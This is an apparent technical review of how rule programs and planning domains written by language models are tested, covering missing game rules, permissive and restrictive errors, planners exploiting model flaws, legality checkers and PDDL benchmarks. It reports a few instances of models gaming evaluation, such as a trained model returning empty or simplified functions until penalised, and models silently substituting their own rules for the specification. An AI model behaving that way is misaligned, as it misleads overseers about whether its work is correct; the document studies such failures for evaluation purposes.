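In the July experiments, giving the language model games in which the tiebreak mattered exposed the error but didn't fix it. With 54 real examples of the tiebreak and 12 rounds of repair, accuracy stopped at 95.9% and the code still had no tiebreak. In a larger run, two sizes of GPT-5.4 made 120 attempts from the incomplete rulebook, with between 40 and 200 games in the first batch and fresh games in every round of repair. None of the resulting programs contained the tiebreak.

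The researcher then found that the error messages had been cutting off before the expected score, which left the language model almost no readable evidence of the tiebreak. The researcher fixed this and ran 12 more attempts with the expected scores printed in full. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak rule, though nine got everything else right. When the rulebook included the tiebreak, the same language models coded it correctly on the first attempt.

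The paper concludes that these language models translate rules but don't infer them. In one of two small trials with Claude Sonnet, the model examined the mismatched positions and decided that calling them draws "already matched the specification". That choice is defensible when a rulebook and some data disagree, and an overseer might even prefer it, but it means that someone should recheck the rulebook when a test fails. The evidence covers three families of language model, two of them with only a handful of attempts. A stronger model might well infer the tiebreak, but it still couldn't infer a rule that its sample had missed.

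### Small games with complete rules

Before planting the tiebreak, the researcher looked for the same failure under ordinary conditions and didn't find it. Two sizes of language model each wrote programs from complete rules for three games, five times per game: a larger form of tic-tac-toe, the chess variant without the tiebreak, and Trike, an abstract game about trapping a pawn. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed. Those 23 were also correct or nearly correct on the states that planners visited, with a largest discrepancy of 0.8%. Most of the failures came from the smaller model, which never wrote a passing program for the chess variant.

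When the rules are complete and random play covers most of what can happen, a program that matches 40 sampled games is probably right, because few errors would go undetected in that many games.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that every reachable position can be checked. The researcher compared a program that had passed the test with the true rules on all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 transitions. The program matched the rules on everything a planner would use: the legal moves while the game is in progress, the result of each move, whether the game is over, and who won. Checking every state amounts to a proof, but it is rarely possible for larger games, since even a modest Trike board has more than 3 million reachable positions.

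The comparison did find 880 other disagreements, all in positions where the game was already over but the program still listed the empty squares as legal moves. Tic-tac-toe has exactly 880 finished positions with an empty square left, so the program was wrong about every one of them. The paper treats these errors as irrelevant, which is fair for a planner, because a planner stops when the game is over and never uses the list of legal moves there.

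A legality check might have to handle that situation. An agent handling refunds may try to pay out on a case that is already closed, and a rule model with this flaw would list the payment as legal. By the definitions used for the locked room, the program has 880 permissive errors despite its perfect score. They are easy to prevent once someone has noticed them, because the program's termination test was correct and the check could run it first. But the acceptance test could not reveal them, because it covers only the queries a planner makes. Anyone who reuses a planner's rule model as a legality check needs to test it on the queries the check will receive, including those that arise when the agent does something pointless or out of order.

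All of these results also rely on comparing the program with true play, which some acceptance tests don't do. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it has the required form, runs without crashing and keeps certain declared facts true, with an optional review by a second language model. In the locked room, a declared fact might be that the door is never both locked and unlocked. The draft that lets the agent unlock the door without a key satisfies that condition. Schwoebel and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the software, report that their checks improved accuracy over accepting programs without checks. But they also report that with a weak language model of 3 billion parameters, the checks accepted every program, and none was correct on every branch of the rules.

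### Rules about what players can see

In games with hidden information, a rule model also has to compute what each player can observe and which hidden states are consistent with those observations. A test that compares full states before and after each move never runs this part of the code.

The researcher demonstrated this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. One program written by a language model was based on the full rules, and another was based on instructions that left out what was hidden. Both programs scored 100% on transitions. The program written without the hiding rule gave the right observation in 2% of cases and the right set of possible hidden states in 18%, while the one based on the full rules scored 100% on both. An organisation's equivalent would be a rule about which records an agent may read. A program could pass every test of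 how actions change the database and still get that rule wrong.

Even a test that checks observations can miss an error if random play never gets far enough to reach it. The July paper shows this with a game called Beacon. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. The players take turns for eight moves each, choosing between two actions every time. The player's own type determines which action is safe, and the other loses immediately. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which is easy for a competent player because a single safe move reveals it.

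A random player survives each turn half the time, so a random game reaches the final guess with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or once in 65,536 games. The researcher wrote a rule model by hand that was correct except in the final round, where it reversed the opponent's type. The model passed all 8,156 checks of its inferences in 2,000 random games. A planner using the model then lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the true rules, whereas two planners with the true rules always drew.

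To catch the error, the researcher only had to replace one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that used the true rules. That planner survives to the final round every time, so its game produced four mismatches and the rule model failed the test. A systematic search that always explored the deepest positions first found the same error after 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search this way, because every unsafe move ends the game and leaves only one path to follow.

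Depth alone doesn't make a game hard to cover with random play. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, 80 random games have a better than 99.7% chance of covering all 12 situations a player can face. In a slightly larger poker game, the longest betting sequences come from reckless raising, so random players reach them more often than good players do. Sampled tests are weakest where staying in the game takes skill. The same is probably true of tasks that take a long run of correct steps, which are the tasks people want capable agents for.

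If a rule model passes a mixed test that includes n games from a trusted planner, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of that planner's games would reach an undetected error. This guarantee doesn't extend to a planner that plays differently.

### Walls, stops and sticky patches

The August paper tests whether the problem also arises in physical control, where positions and speeds vary continuously. It uses three simulators: a cart on a track with a wall, a pendulum with a hard stop, and an object moving on a plane with two circular patches that stop it. In each, the language model receives the equations of motion but not the rule about the obstacle.

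With the cart's wall in its main position, about 1.1% of random runs touch it, so a sample of 40 runs should miss it entirely 63% of the time. Of 40 independent samples, 20 missed it. Every program written from those 20 samples omitted the wall and passed its test with a perfect score.

The consequences were much worse than in the chess variant. The simulator has a modest reward on the near side of the wall and a large one beyond it. A planner whose rule model includes the wall takes the modest reward and scores about 17.8. Without the wall in its model, the planner scores about 0.02, because it heads for the large reward, hits the wall, and makes the same plan again at every step until time runs out.

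When the sample included contact with the obstacle, the language models did far better than they had with the tiebreak. Across the cart and the pendulum, they recovered the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, usually as a single line stating that the cart stops at position 8. The paper suggests that a sudden jump in the numbers is easier to learn from than a rule about who wins. The 111 attempts aren't independent, because some of them share a sample. Of the 56 distinct samples, counted separately for each simulator, 50 led to the exact rule in every attempt.

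Two of the six failures were narrow patches that handled only the collisions in the recordings, and the acceptance test rejected both. The other four are more worrying because they passed. Each had the correct pendulum stop plus a second stop on the opposite side that doesn't exist, and no recorded run reached the false stop. This resembles a restrictive error, since the rule model treats reachable positions as blocked. Three of the four also passed two further tests, on 40 and 100 fresh runs. A systematic comparison over a grid of positions caught all four.

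The language models never recovered the region in 156 attempts with at least one patch in the sample. Some of these attempts used square patches instead of circular ones, and some included extra guidance and three times the repair budget. Many programs replaced the circle with a straight boundary, the kind of rule that had worked for the cart. The samples often contained enough information to find the circle, since a standard least-squares method for fitting circles found it on 12 of 20. When the researcher spread the contacts more widely around the edge, that method succeeded on all 20 samples, while the language model still succeeded on none. Given the shape and the centre, the language model worked out the missing radius exactly in all 20 attempts.

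The 0 out of 156 reflects a failure of repair, not of testing. The acceptance test rejected nearly all of these programs, and a second, independent sample rejected the eight circular patches that had passed the first. An overseer here would at least know that the rule model was wrong, and so would be much better off than the owner of the cart without a wall.

That second sample is useful in general. When the researcher retested the August programs on runs that had played no part in writing them, 40 of the 650 that had scored 100% on their own samples failed. For a rule that the rulebook omits, a fresh test of equal size also doubles N. For the cart's wall, this lowers the predicted chance of missing it from 63% with one sample to 40% with two. But fresh random runs tend to visit the same places as the old ones, so a place that random play hardly ever visits will probably be missing from both.

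### Testing where the planner goes

The cart's planner found the error because a planner searches for the best outcomes, and an error that makes some outcome look better than it is will attract that search. The sampled test gave little protection. If the errors are smooth, agreement on the sample guarantees rough agreement in nearby states, but the August paper found that the region covered by this guarantee contained only 1.9% of the states the misled planner consulted.

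The effect depends on the planner. The cart's planner compares random sequences of actions and picks the best. The cross-entropy method instead samples action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats. With this method, the same simulators barely reduced performance in play, because the search seldom crossed the missing boundary. The paper rightly does not call this safety, since a search that misses false rewards can also miss real ones.

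Independent evidence suggests the cross-entropy method is no safer in general. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested it on world models that other groups had released. These models are neural networks rather than code, and their errors are spread more widely than one missing rule. On a task of moving between two rooms through a door, the planner's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search and then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted outcome kept improving. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the planner ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved earlier in the search. In the other six, it failed 8% or less.

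The world model couldn't be used to identify its own bad plans. In the room task, its predicted outcomes separated plans that worked from plans that didn't about as well as chance. Tian and colleagues instead recommend carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search and counting the problems that an earlier plan solved but a later one fails, starting with about 50 problems. The same test would suit a code world model with a reference engine. The tester should search for at least as long as the planner will in use, because a shorter search may stop before it finds the flaw.

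The choice of planner is less obvious, because planners expose different errors depending on which rules they use. In Beacon, a planner with the true rules exposed the error by playing well enough to reach it. In the cart simulator, the planner with the true rules never touched the wall in 20 episodes because it had no reason to go there, so a rule model with no wall would have matched recordings of its runs perfectly. The planner misled by the faulty rule model hit the wall every time. Planning with the true rules therefore exposes errors in the states that good play needs to reach, while planning with the candidate rule model exposes opportunities that the model wrongly predicts. A permissive error often creates such an opportunity, like the two-step plan for entering the locked room without a key, so a tester who cares about legality should run both kinds of plan.

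Both approaches need a safe place to carry out the plans. Without a reference engine, the remaining option is a runtime monitor. *OPINE-World* (2026), an agent that plans with rules it has written for unfamiliar puzzle games, has one built in. At the first wrong prediction, it abandons the rest of the plan and saves the case as evidence for a repair. The August paper tried a similar defence by having the planner avoid any place where a prediction had already failed. One collision was enough to free the cart and the pendulum, but with the circular patches in their most distant position, the planner stayed stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. In both schemes, the agent has to make a mistake once before it can be corrected.

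## Tests in games whose rules are known

The July and August experiments mostly used rules chosen because random play would miss them. Lehrach and colleagues chose ten games for their variety, so their results are a better guide to how well a language model writes ordinary rules.

### Ten games in Python

Six of the games already existed: tic-tac-toe, connect four, backgammon, gin rummy, a small form of poker called Leduc, and a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of items. The researchers made up the other four, because a language model may have seen code for existing games during training. Generalised tic-tac-toe requires four in a row on a six-by-six board. Generalised chess is played on a five-by-five board, and the July paper later added a tiebreak to it. In Quadranto, two players hunt each other on a small grid, and each knows only which quarter the other is in. In Hand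 of War, each player chooses a card from a hand of three, and whoever plays the higher card takes both.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs, using the tree-search version of the repair loop. For the five games with hidden information, the main experiment used an *open deck*, meaning that the recordings showed everything, including the opponent's cards. The 10,000 transitions for the comparison with OpenSpiel came from 100 new games. Each player in those games was randomly assigned to play random moves or to use a planner with the true rules, so the test also included positions that take skill to reach. The test compared the lists of legal actions as well as the next states, so it could detect both permissive and restrictive errors.

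The last column below converts the accuracy on new games into the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right, assuming errors are independent.

| Game | Hidden information | Accuracy on recordings | Accuracy on new games | Calls to the language model | Chance of 50 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Connect four | No | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.0 | 100% |
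| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | No | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Generalised chess (new) | No | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.2 | 100% |
| Backgammon | No | 1.000 | 0.999 | 16.8 | 97% |
| Quadranto (new) | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6.0 | 100% |
| Leduc poker | Yes | 1.000 | 0.998 | 4.4 | 89% |
| Bargaining | Yes | 1.000 | 0.983 | 23.0 | 42% |
| Hand of War (new) | Yes | 1.000 | 0.981 | 144.0 | 39% |
| Gin rummy | Yes | 0.782 | 0.746 | 500.0 | Under 0.0001% |

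In nine of the ten games, the programs passed their acceptance test with a perfect score. On new playthroughs, they made no errors in five of those nine games and some errors in the other four. The 10,000 transitions come from only 100 playthroughs, so by the 3/n rule, an error that affects up to about 3% of playthroughs could have gone undetected even where the result was perfect.

Three of the four new games had no errors, so unfamiliar rules don't seem to have been the main difficulty. Gin rummy was hard because of its complicated ending. A player who "knocks" lays out sets and runs of cards one at a time, the opponent may add cards to them, and the program then has to compare the leftover cards and apply the right bonuses. After 500 calls, the gin rummy programs still failed more than a fifth of the tests on their own recordings, so an overseer would have known not to use them. The errors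 in bargaining and Hand of War are more concerning because those programs passed their tests.

### From steps to whole games

If a program is right on a share p of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n steps in a row right is

pⁿ

which has the same form as the chance that n test games all miss a rule. For Hand of War, 0.981 sounds close to perfect, but 0.981⁵⁰ is only about 39%. A real game of Hand of War is shorter than that. The deck has 16 cards, so the players make about a dozen moves after the deal, and the chance of getting 12 right is about 80%.

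Errors in code are rarely independent, though, because a wrong line gives a wrong answer every time the situation it handles comes up. The accuracy figure gives only the average number of errors, which for Hand of War is 0.93 per 50 steps. The share of 50-step games without errors could be anywhere from 7%, if every error fell in a different game, to 98%, if the errors fell in as few games as possible. The figures also average over several programs, since the numbers of calls are fractional, so one bad program might account for most of the errors. Testers could remove this uncertainty by reporting the share of whole games that a program gets entirely right.

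The figure that matters depends on how the rule model is used. A legality check that reads the real state before every action isn't affected by earlier mistakes. At 98.1% accuracy, it would give at most 19 wrong answers in 1,000. A planner simulates many steps ahead, so one wrong state early in the simulation can make every later state wrong.

### Winning by forfeit

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. The agent searched for moves with its generated program, while Gemini chose its moves directly. The agent's most lopsided scores came in gin rummy, where its program was least accurate. It won by an average of 121 points per game when going first and 123 when going second.

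Gemini forfeited 99 of the 100 games in the first case and all 100 in the second. A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or crashing, and the arena didn't show players which moves were legal. Carter Wendelken, a co-author of the study, said in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026) that the researchers had turned off retries, so a single illegal move ended the game.

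The gin rummy scores reflect almost nothing but forfeits. In all six pairings of opponent and turn order, the average score equals 123 points times the difference between the two players' forfeit rates, so games that nobody forfeited contributed nothing to the averages. Against a planner with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its games and lost by 116 points on average. It also lost slightly to a player that chose random legal moves.

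The program's measured accuracy was higher in the matches against Gemini (90%) than on the held-out test (75%), probably because the matches ended before the program had to handle the complicated scoring.

Forfeits also decided all 200 backgammon games against Gemini and 189 of the 200 games of generalised chess. They decided only three connect four games, so the agent's wins there came from better play. When an opponent often breaks the rules, match results mostly reflect how often it does so.

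Matches against a planner with the true rules are more informative, and the backgammon result is strange. The generated program predicted 99.9% of new transitions correctly, yet the agent using it won only 8% of games when it went first and 7% when it went second. These figures are hard to reconcile with Lehrach and colleagues' statement that the two planners were similarly good in all the games without hidden information. The dice may partly explain the losses, because the functions that the language model had to write list the possible rolls but not their probabilities. A planner that treated all 21 combinations as equally likely would expect doubles 29% of the time instead of 17%. That error hardly seems large enough to make the agent lose more than nine games in ten, and the paper gives no other reason.

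Accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance in Hand of War. With programs that were 98% accurate, the agent lost more games to the random player than it won.

The researchers also tried to weed out bad programs without using the true rules, as an overseer with no reference engine would have to. For each game with hidden information, they generated five programs and had agents using them play each other, with one of the programs standing in for the real game. They rejected the programs whose agents did clearly worse than the best. This can expose a program that disagrees with the others, but not a mistake that all five share. The gin rummy programs whose agents forfeited 94% of their games against the planner that used the true rules had passed this selection.

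### Bargaining with no rulebook

The rulebook for the bargaining game contains hardly any rules. It says that bargaining isn't a game with fixed rules and gives general advice, such as knowing one's limits and making small concessions. The generated program includes three kinds of item and a limit of ten turns, neither of which the rulebook mentions, so Gemini must have worked these out from the recordings and the failed tests.

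That qualifies the July finding that language models translate rules but don't infer them. However, every recorded game contained evidence for the three kinds of item, while the tiebreak came up in one game in 40. A language model can apparently fill in a rule when evidence for it appears constantly.

The appendix prints one of the bargaining programs, and the tests missed that two of its functions are inconsistent about which deals are possible. The program contains a fixed list of opening deals, each specifying the items in the pool and their value to each player, with a comment that the list is "likely for deterministic testing or analysis". The function for legal actions allows only the deals on this list. But the function that guesses the opponent's hidden values picks each one at random from 0 to 10 without using the list. In nearly all the listed deals, the pool is worth exactly ten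 points to each player, which random values will seldom produce.

Programs for this game still scored 100% on the tests of hidden information, on both the recordings and new games. Those tests check only whether a guessed history reproduces what the player saw, and a player never sees what the items are worth to the opponent.

The closed-deck version, written from recordings of only one player's view, is less accurate. The printed program randomly generates 20 deals and allows no others. Its item values run from 0 to 6, although the other program's list includes values as high as 10. If that list is accurate, the closed-deck program makes restrictive errors about the dealer's moves and probably permissive ones too. It also assumes that the three kinds of item are always worth 3, 3 and 4 to the opponent, "for reproducibility". Closed-deck bargaining programs passed every test on their recordings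 but only 67% of the same kind of test on new games.

A reader who knew the game could spot the invented deals in a few minutes, because comments in the file mark them. Here an overseer would have learned more from reading the file than from its perfect score on the recordings.

### Legal moves in 145 games

Lou and colleagues try to avoid the difficulty of writing a whole game. In their AutoHarness system, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two functions. `propose_action(board)` returns a move, and `is_legal_action(board, action)` returns whether a given move is legal. Wendelken describes the second function as a partial world model that predicts only whether a move is valid, instead of the next state.

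Both functions read the board as text. Some games print the valid moves next to the board, so the researchers removed that list to prevent the code from copying it. They then used the same kind of tree search as in the earlier study. After each run, the language model received up to five failed steps with their error messages and rewrote the code. This took an average of 14.5 rounds in the 32 games that the researchers later used for full matches, and 64 rounds in chess.

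The code was then tested on ten new runs of each game, each 1,000 moves long, and every move was legal in all 145 games. Only a little over 50 of the games are distinct, since the list includes variants such as 13 versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048. The result is still impressive because the distinct games include chess, Othello and Stratego.

But it mainly concerns the function that proposes moves. As the paper describes training, the moves come from `propose_action`, and `is_legal_action` judges only those. Suppose that White is about to make the first move in a game of chess and `propose_action` always returns e2e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares. This checker would get a perfect score:

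```
def is_legal_action(board, action):
    return action == propose_action(board)
```

White has 20 legal opening moves, and the checker refuses 19 of them at no cost to its score. The opposite checker would do just as well:

```
def is_legal_action(board, action):
    return True
```

This checker approves every illegal move in chess, but no illegal move ever reaches it, because `propose_action` makes only legal ones. So despite the 100% figure, the checker, which is the part an overseer would want to use, could still reject legal moves or approve illegal ones.

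The training may have been stricter than the paper's description. In Snorkel AI's transcript, Wendelken recalled that the feedback included whether the checker was correct in each instance. If so, refusing a legal move would count against the code whenever `propose_action` proposed that move. The prompt also asks for a random valid move, which would expose the checker to more cases if the language model followed the instruction. But the score doesn't reward variety, and both of the checkers above would still pass with a proposer that always made the same choice.

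The full matches tested the checker on moves from another source. There, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the moves and the checker decided whether to send them back. In seven of the 16 one-player games, some of the moves played were still illegal. These are the four games with the lowest rates:

| Game | Legal moves without the checker | Legal moves with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% |
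| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% |
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% |

It is unclear from the paper whether the checker approved some illegal moves or the system eventually played moves that the checker had rejected. Either way, the paper's claim that the harness prevents all illegal moves is true of the test runs but not of these matches. In Peg Jump, the search had stopped after one round because the first code scored already made only legal moves. When Lou and colleagues trained code to choose moves without a language model, all its moves were legal in all 16 games. This is consistent with the suspicion that the code is more reliable at choosing its own moves than at checking moves proposed by something else.

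The checkers still removed most of the illegal moves, and with their help Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%. These wins are also indirect evidence that the checkers weren't extremely restrictive. If they had allowed only one move in each position, Flash would have had no choices, and it would probably have played worse.

A reader might be able to spot a restrictive error in the code, but the appendix prints only excerpts and no complete `is_legal_action`. The chess excerpt includes a function that checks whether a square is under attack, and it seems to handle each kind of piece correctly. Wrongly refused moves would be more likely in special cases such as castling and en passant, which the excerpt doesn't cover.

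The code in the Minesweeper excerpt treats a losing move as an illegal one. When the only squares left are those it has classified as mines, it stops with an error message that no legal actions are available, although uncovering a mine is legal and loses the game. This mistake is harmless in a function that proposes moves, but in a checker it would be a restrictive error.

The researchers could easily have measured both kinds of error in the chess checker. The game's original text lists every valid move, so they had an answer key for each position before they removed the list. They could have counted how many listed moves the checker refused and how many unlisted moves it accepted.

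### Asking for the list directly

Świechowski and colleagues asked language models to list the legal actions in 35 games. They scored each list with the *Jaccard index*, which falls both when a list omits legal actions and when it includes illegal ones. The index is the number of actions that appear in both the model's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either, so it is 1 only if the lists are identical. A checker that allows only e2e4 would score 1/20, or 0.05, in the opening position of chess. The researchers also counted how often the list was exactly right.

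| Language model | Average Jaccard index | Lists exactly right | Exactly right in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.963 | 84% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.886 | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.865 | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.486 | 14% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs for Lehrach and colleagues. Its program for generalised chess listed the legal moves correctly in every transition tested, while its direct answers for ordinary chess were exactly right 15% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ordinary chess has a larger board and many more special rules. Still, a program only has to state each rule correctly once, and the computer then applies it to every piece. A language model that answers directly has to apply the rules again in each position and can overlook a move each time.

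The Jaccard index treats the two kinds of error alike, so it doesn't indicate whether a model's mistakes are dangerous. Some of the mistakes were permissive, such as proposing diagonal moves in a game that allows movement in only four directions. The rules define legal moves using a separate relation called "adjacent", and the researchers suspect that the models made a mistake when combining the two definitions.

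Gemini made a different mistake in a trading game called Farmers. The game's formal description accidentally omits two rules about goods that players lose when they acquire something else, but Gemini predicted the next state as if those rules were there. When asked directly whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omissions. An overseer might welcome such a correction, but not if Gemini made it silently. If Gemini had written the game as a program, the extra rules would have been in the file, where someone could accept or delete them.

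Meaningful names helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the exact state after five moves 73% of the time when the rules used their original words, such as "capture". This fell to 64% when random strings replaced those words, and to 52% with unrelated dictionary words. The models were partly relying on what the words usually mean, which is a risk if an organisation uses an ordinary word in an unusual way.

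These five-move tests also show that pⁿ is a rough estimate of accuracy over longer sequences and can be too low or too high. In chess, Gemini predicted 85% of single steps correctly, which implies 44% for five steps, but it achieved 65%. In checkers, it made no single-step errors in the sample but got only 65% of five-step predictions right. The single-step and five-step tests start from different positions, and the five-step test also requires the model to work out the starting state.

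### Training a small model to write games

The code-writing results so far depend on large models and repeated repair. Wendelken reports that each step up in model size produced noticeably better programs. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write a game in one attempt.

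They collected 30 games, trained on 23 and kept seven for testing, including the four that Lehrach and colleagues had made up. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate correct programs. In the second, it wrote its own programs and received a reward based on four groups of checks:

- whether the code loads and has the required functions;
- whether it behaves consistently in random play, for example by never crashing and by listing no legal actions once the game is over;
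- whether it gives the right result in about five short scenarios per game;
- whether its guesses about hidden information match what a player has seen.

The researchers then had each model write 25 programs for each test game. These are the average scores, with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o for comparison:

| Checks | Before training | After both stages | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the code | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
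| Consistent behaviour | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Scenarios based on the rules | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Hidden information | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

Training helped, but the programs still got most of the scenarios wrong. A tester can run the first two groups of checks without knowing the rules, but those results did not reliably predict performance on the third. In gin rummy, GPT-4o scored 100% for the form of its code and 80% for consistent behaviour, but failed every scenario.

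Lehrach and colleagues got much better results, but their model was larger and also had recorded games and many chances to repair its code, so the low scores don't contradict theirs. The scenario scores are also less reliable than a comparison with OpenSpiel, because a large language model wrote the scenarios from the rules, and Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. Each game has so few scenarios that one bad one can change the score considerably. In the board game Y, the small trained model scored 34% and GPT-4o only 19%.

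In several programs, the trained model left a comment saying that the function for hidden information was too difficult and that it had written a simplified version. The researchers had to add a penalty for functions that just returned an empty result.

The reward also depends little on whether the program lists the legal actions correctly, which is the property that matters most for a legality check. After replaying a scenario, the published test code checks whether the game is over, whose turn it is, who won and whether the rewards have the right sign, but it doesn't compare the list of legal actions with a correct one. The paper mentions scenarios that check whether the program rejects an illegal move, but a program could pass those and still reject many legal moves. The researchers already have a tested implementation of each of the 30 games, so they could add a full comparison of the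 lists with little extra work.

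## Tests of planning domains and simulators written from a description

Testers can compare a game's rule model with a game engine that lists every legal move. A rule model for a warehouse or a hospital queue usually starts from a written description, and testers often can't compare it as fully. A generated PDDL domain can do well on several common tests and still let an agent unlock a door without the key.

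### Four ways to score a planning domain

The most basic test is whether standard software can read, or *parse*, the file. The next is whether a planner can solve problems with it. A third test compares each action's preconditions and effects with those in a reference domain. Oswald and colleagues introduced a fourth, the plan swap, in which plans made under either domain's rules must work under the other's.

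Comparisons with a reference usually use the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. For preconditions, precision is the share of generated preconditions that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference preconditions that are in the generated domain. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is 1 only for a perfect match.

The true rules of the locked room have five preconditions: one for take-key, two for unlock and two for enter. The table shows the results of testing four faulty drafts on a single problem in which the lamp is on.

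| Fault in the draft | Parses | Planner finds a plan | F1 for preconditions | Passes the plan swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelt keyword | No | No | None | No |
| Unlock never makes the door unlocked | Yes | No | 1.00 | No |
| Unlock doesn't require the key | Yes | Yes, in two steps | 0.89 | No |
| Unlock needlessly requires the lamp | Yes | Yes, in three steps | 0.91 | Yes |

Parsing is a weaker test than solving, because a planner can't use a file that it can't read. The F1 score is harder to rank. If every precondition and effect matches the reference, the two domains allow the same plans, but a near-perfect match guarantees very little. The draft that lacks the key condition and the draft that adds a needless lamp condition have almost the same score, although only the first lets the agent do something forbidden. Of the four tests, only the plan swap clearly rejects the draft with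 no key condition. The plan swap misses the lamp error because nobody tested a dark hall.

Counting solved problems favours permissive errors. If someone deletes a precondition, every action that was applicable before is still applicable and has the same effects, so every old plan still works and new problems may become solvable. Suppose a second problem has no key in the hall. The true rules allow no solution, but the draft without the key condition still gives the plan unlock, enter. This draft therefore solves two problems out of two, while the correct domain solves one. Testers can correct for this by including problems that should be impossible and counting any plan for them as a failure.

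### Errors in preconditions and effects

Errors in effects can also be permissive or restrictive, but they show up a step later.

| Error | Example in the locked room | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Unlock doesn't require the key | Permissive |
| Extra precondition | Unlock requires the lamp | Restrictive |
| Missing added fact | Take-key doesn't add holding-key | Restrictive later: the agent can't unlock the door |
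| Extra added fact | Take-key also adds unlocked | Permissive later: the agent can enter at once |
| Missing removed fact | Take-key leaves key-on-hook in place | Permissive later: the agent can take the key again |
| Extra removed fact | Unlock also removes in-hall | Restrictive later: the agent can't enter |

This assumes that every precondition requires a fact to be present, as in the locked room. If a precondition requires a fact to be absent, the last four results reverse. All six errors matter to a planner, but only the first two affect a legality check that reads the real state.

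### How often language models get a domain right

In 2024, Oswald and colleagues took nine correct domains and replaced one action at a time with a version written by a language model. The best model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote valid PDDL 94% of the time, but only 25% of the resulting domains passed the plan swap. The true share of correct domains may be even lower, because the swap used only two simple problems per domain.

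*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 20 newer models, including GPT-4o. Almost every action that parsed also fitted the rest of its domain, with the right types and numbers of arguments. Scores were much lower on the plan swap. LLaMA models did very badly because they wrote ":preconditions" instead of ":precondition". That mistake is easy to catch because the file won't parse, whereas a missing precondition passes both of the easier tests.

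Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, built a much larger benchmark. They started from 1,801 PDDL files and kept 103 domains, for which computer science graduates wrote plain-English descriptions. The descriptions name the facts and actions but leave out the preconditions and effects so that the language model has to infer them.

DeepSeek-R1 produced domains that parsed 89% of the time after up to three rounds of correcting syntax errors. Its F1 scores were 65% for preconditions and 67% for effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71% and 73% when it also saw two worked examples. A domain that doesn't parse seems to count as zero, so DeepSeek-R1's average F1 score for preconditions was about 73% among the domains that did parse.

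In one domain, which resembles the locked room, a robot moves around a grid, picks up keys and unlocks places. The unlock action has ten preconditions, and a draft that left out only the one about holding the key would get an F1 score of 0.95 on those preconditions.

Hu and colleagues also wrote detailed descriptions that spell out the preconditions and effects, and these improved the scores. But the detailed description of the grid has gaps too. It requires the robot's arm to be empty before it picks up a key, but omits that the arm is no longer empty afterwards. A literal translation would let the robot collect any number of keys, which is a permissive error. The description of unlocking omits that the place becomes open, which it must be before the robot can move there, so a literal translation would leave the robot stuck outside. An organisation's written policy could easily have gaps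 like these, and a language model would have to guess how to fill them.

These scores come from older models. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models on 106 problems from four domains. One domain, Ring and Peg, was new, so the models can't have seen it in training. A language model receives a short description and writes both the domain and the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. It can call a syntax checker, a planner and a second copy of itself that looks for mistakes in the resulting plan. The final plan then runs in a simulator with the true rules.

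| Language model | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails under the true rules | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The best model's plans worked on 90% of the problems. When DeepSeek v4 Flash planned directly, without writing PDDL, it solved 75% and failed on every problem with more than 100 objects. But writing PDDL doesn't help by itself. The same model solved only 45% and 35% with adapted versions of two earlier PDDL-writing methods.

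The 90% is weaker evidence about legality, because it means only that one plan per problem worked. The same domain may allow forbidden actions that this plan didn't use, or reject other plans that would also have worked. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the generated domains are equivalent to the true ones. A plan swap on the same files would be useful, though it would first require matching up the different names the language model chose for its facts.

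### Repair removes restrictive errors first

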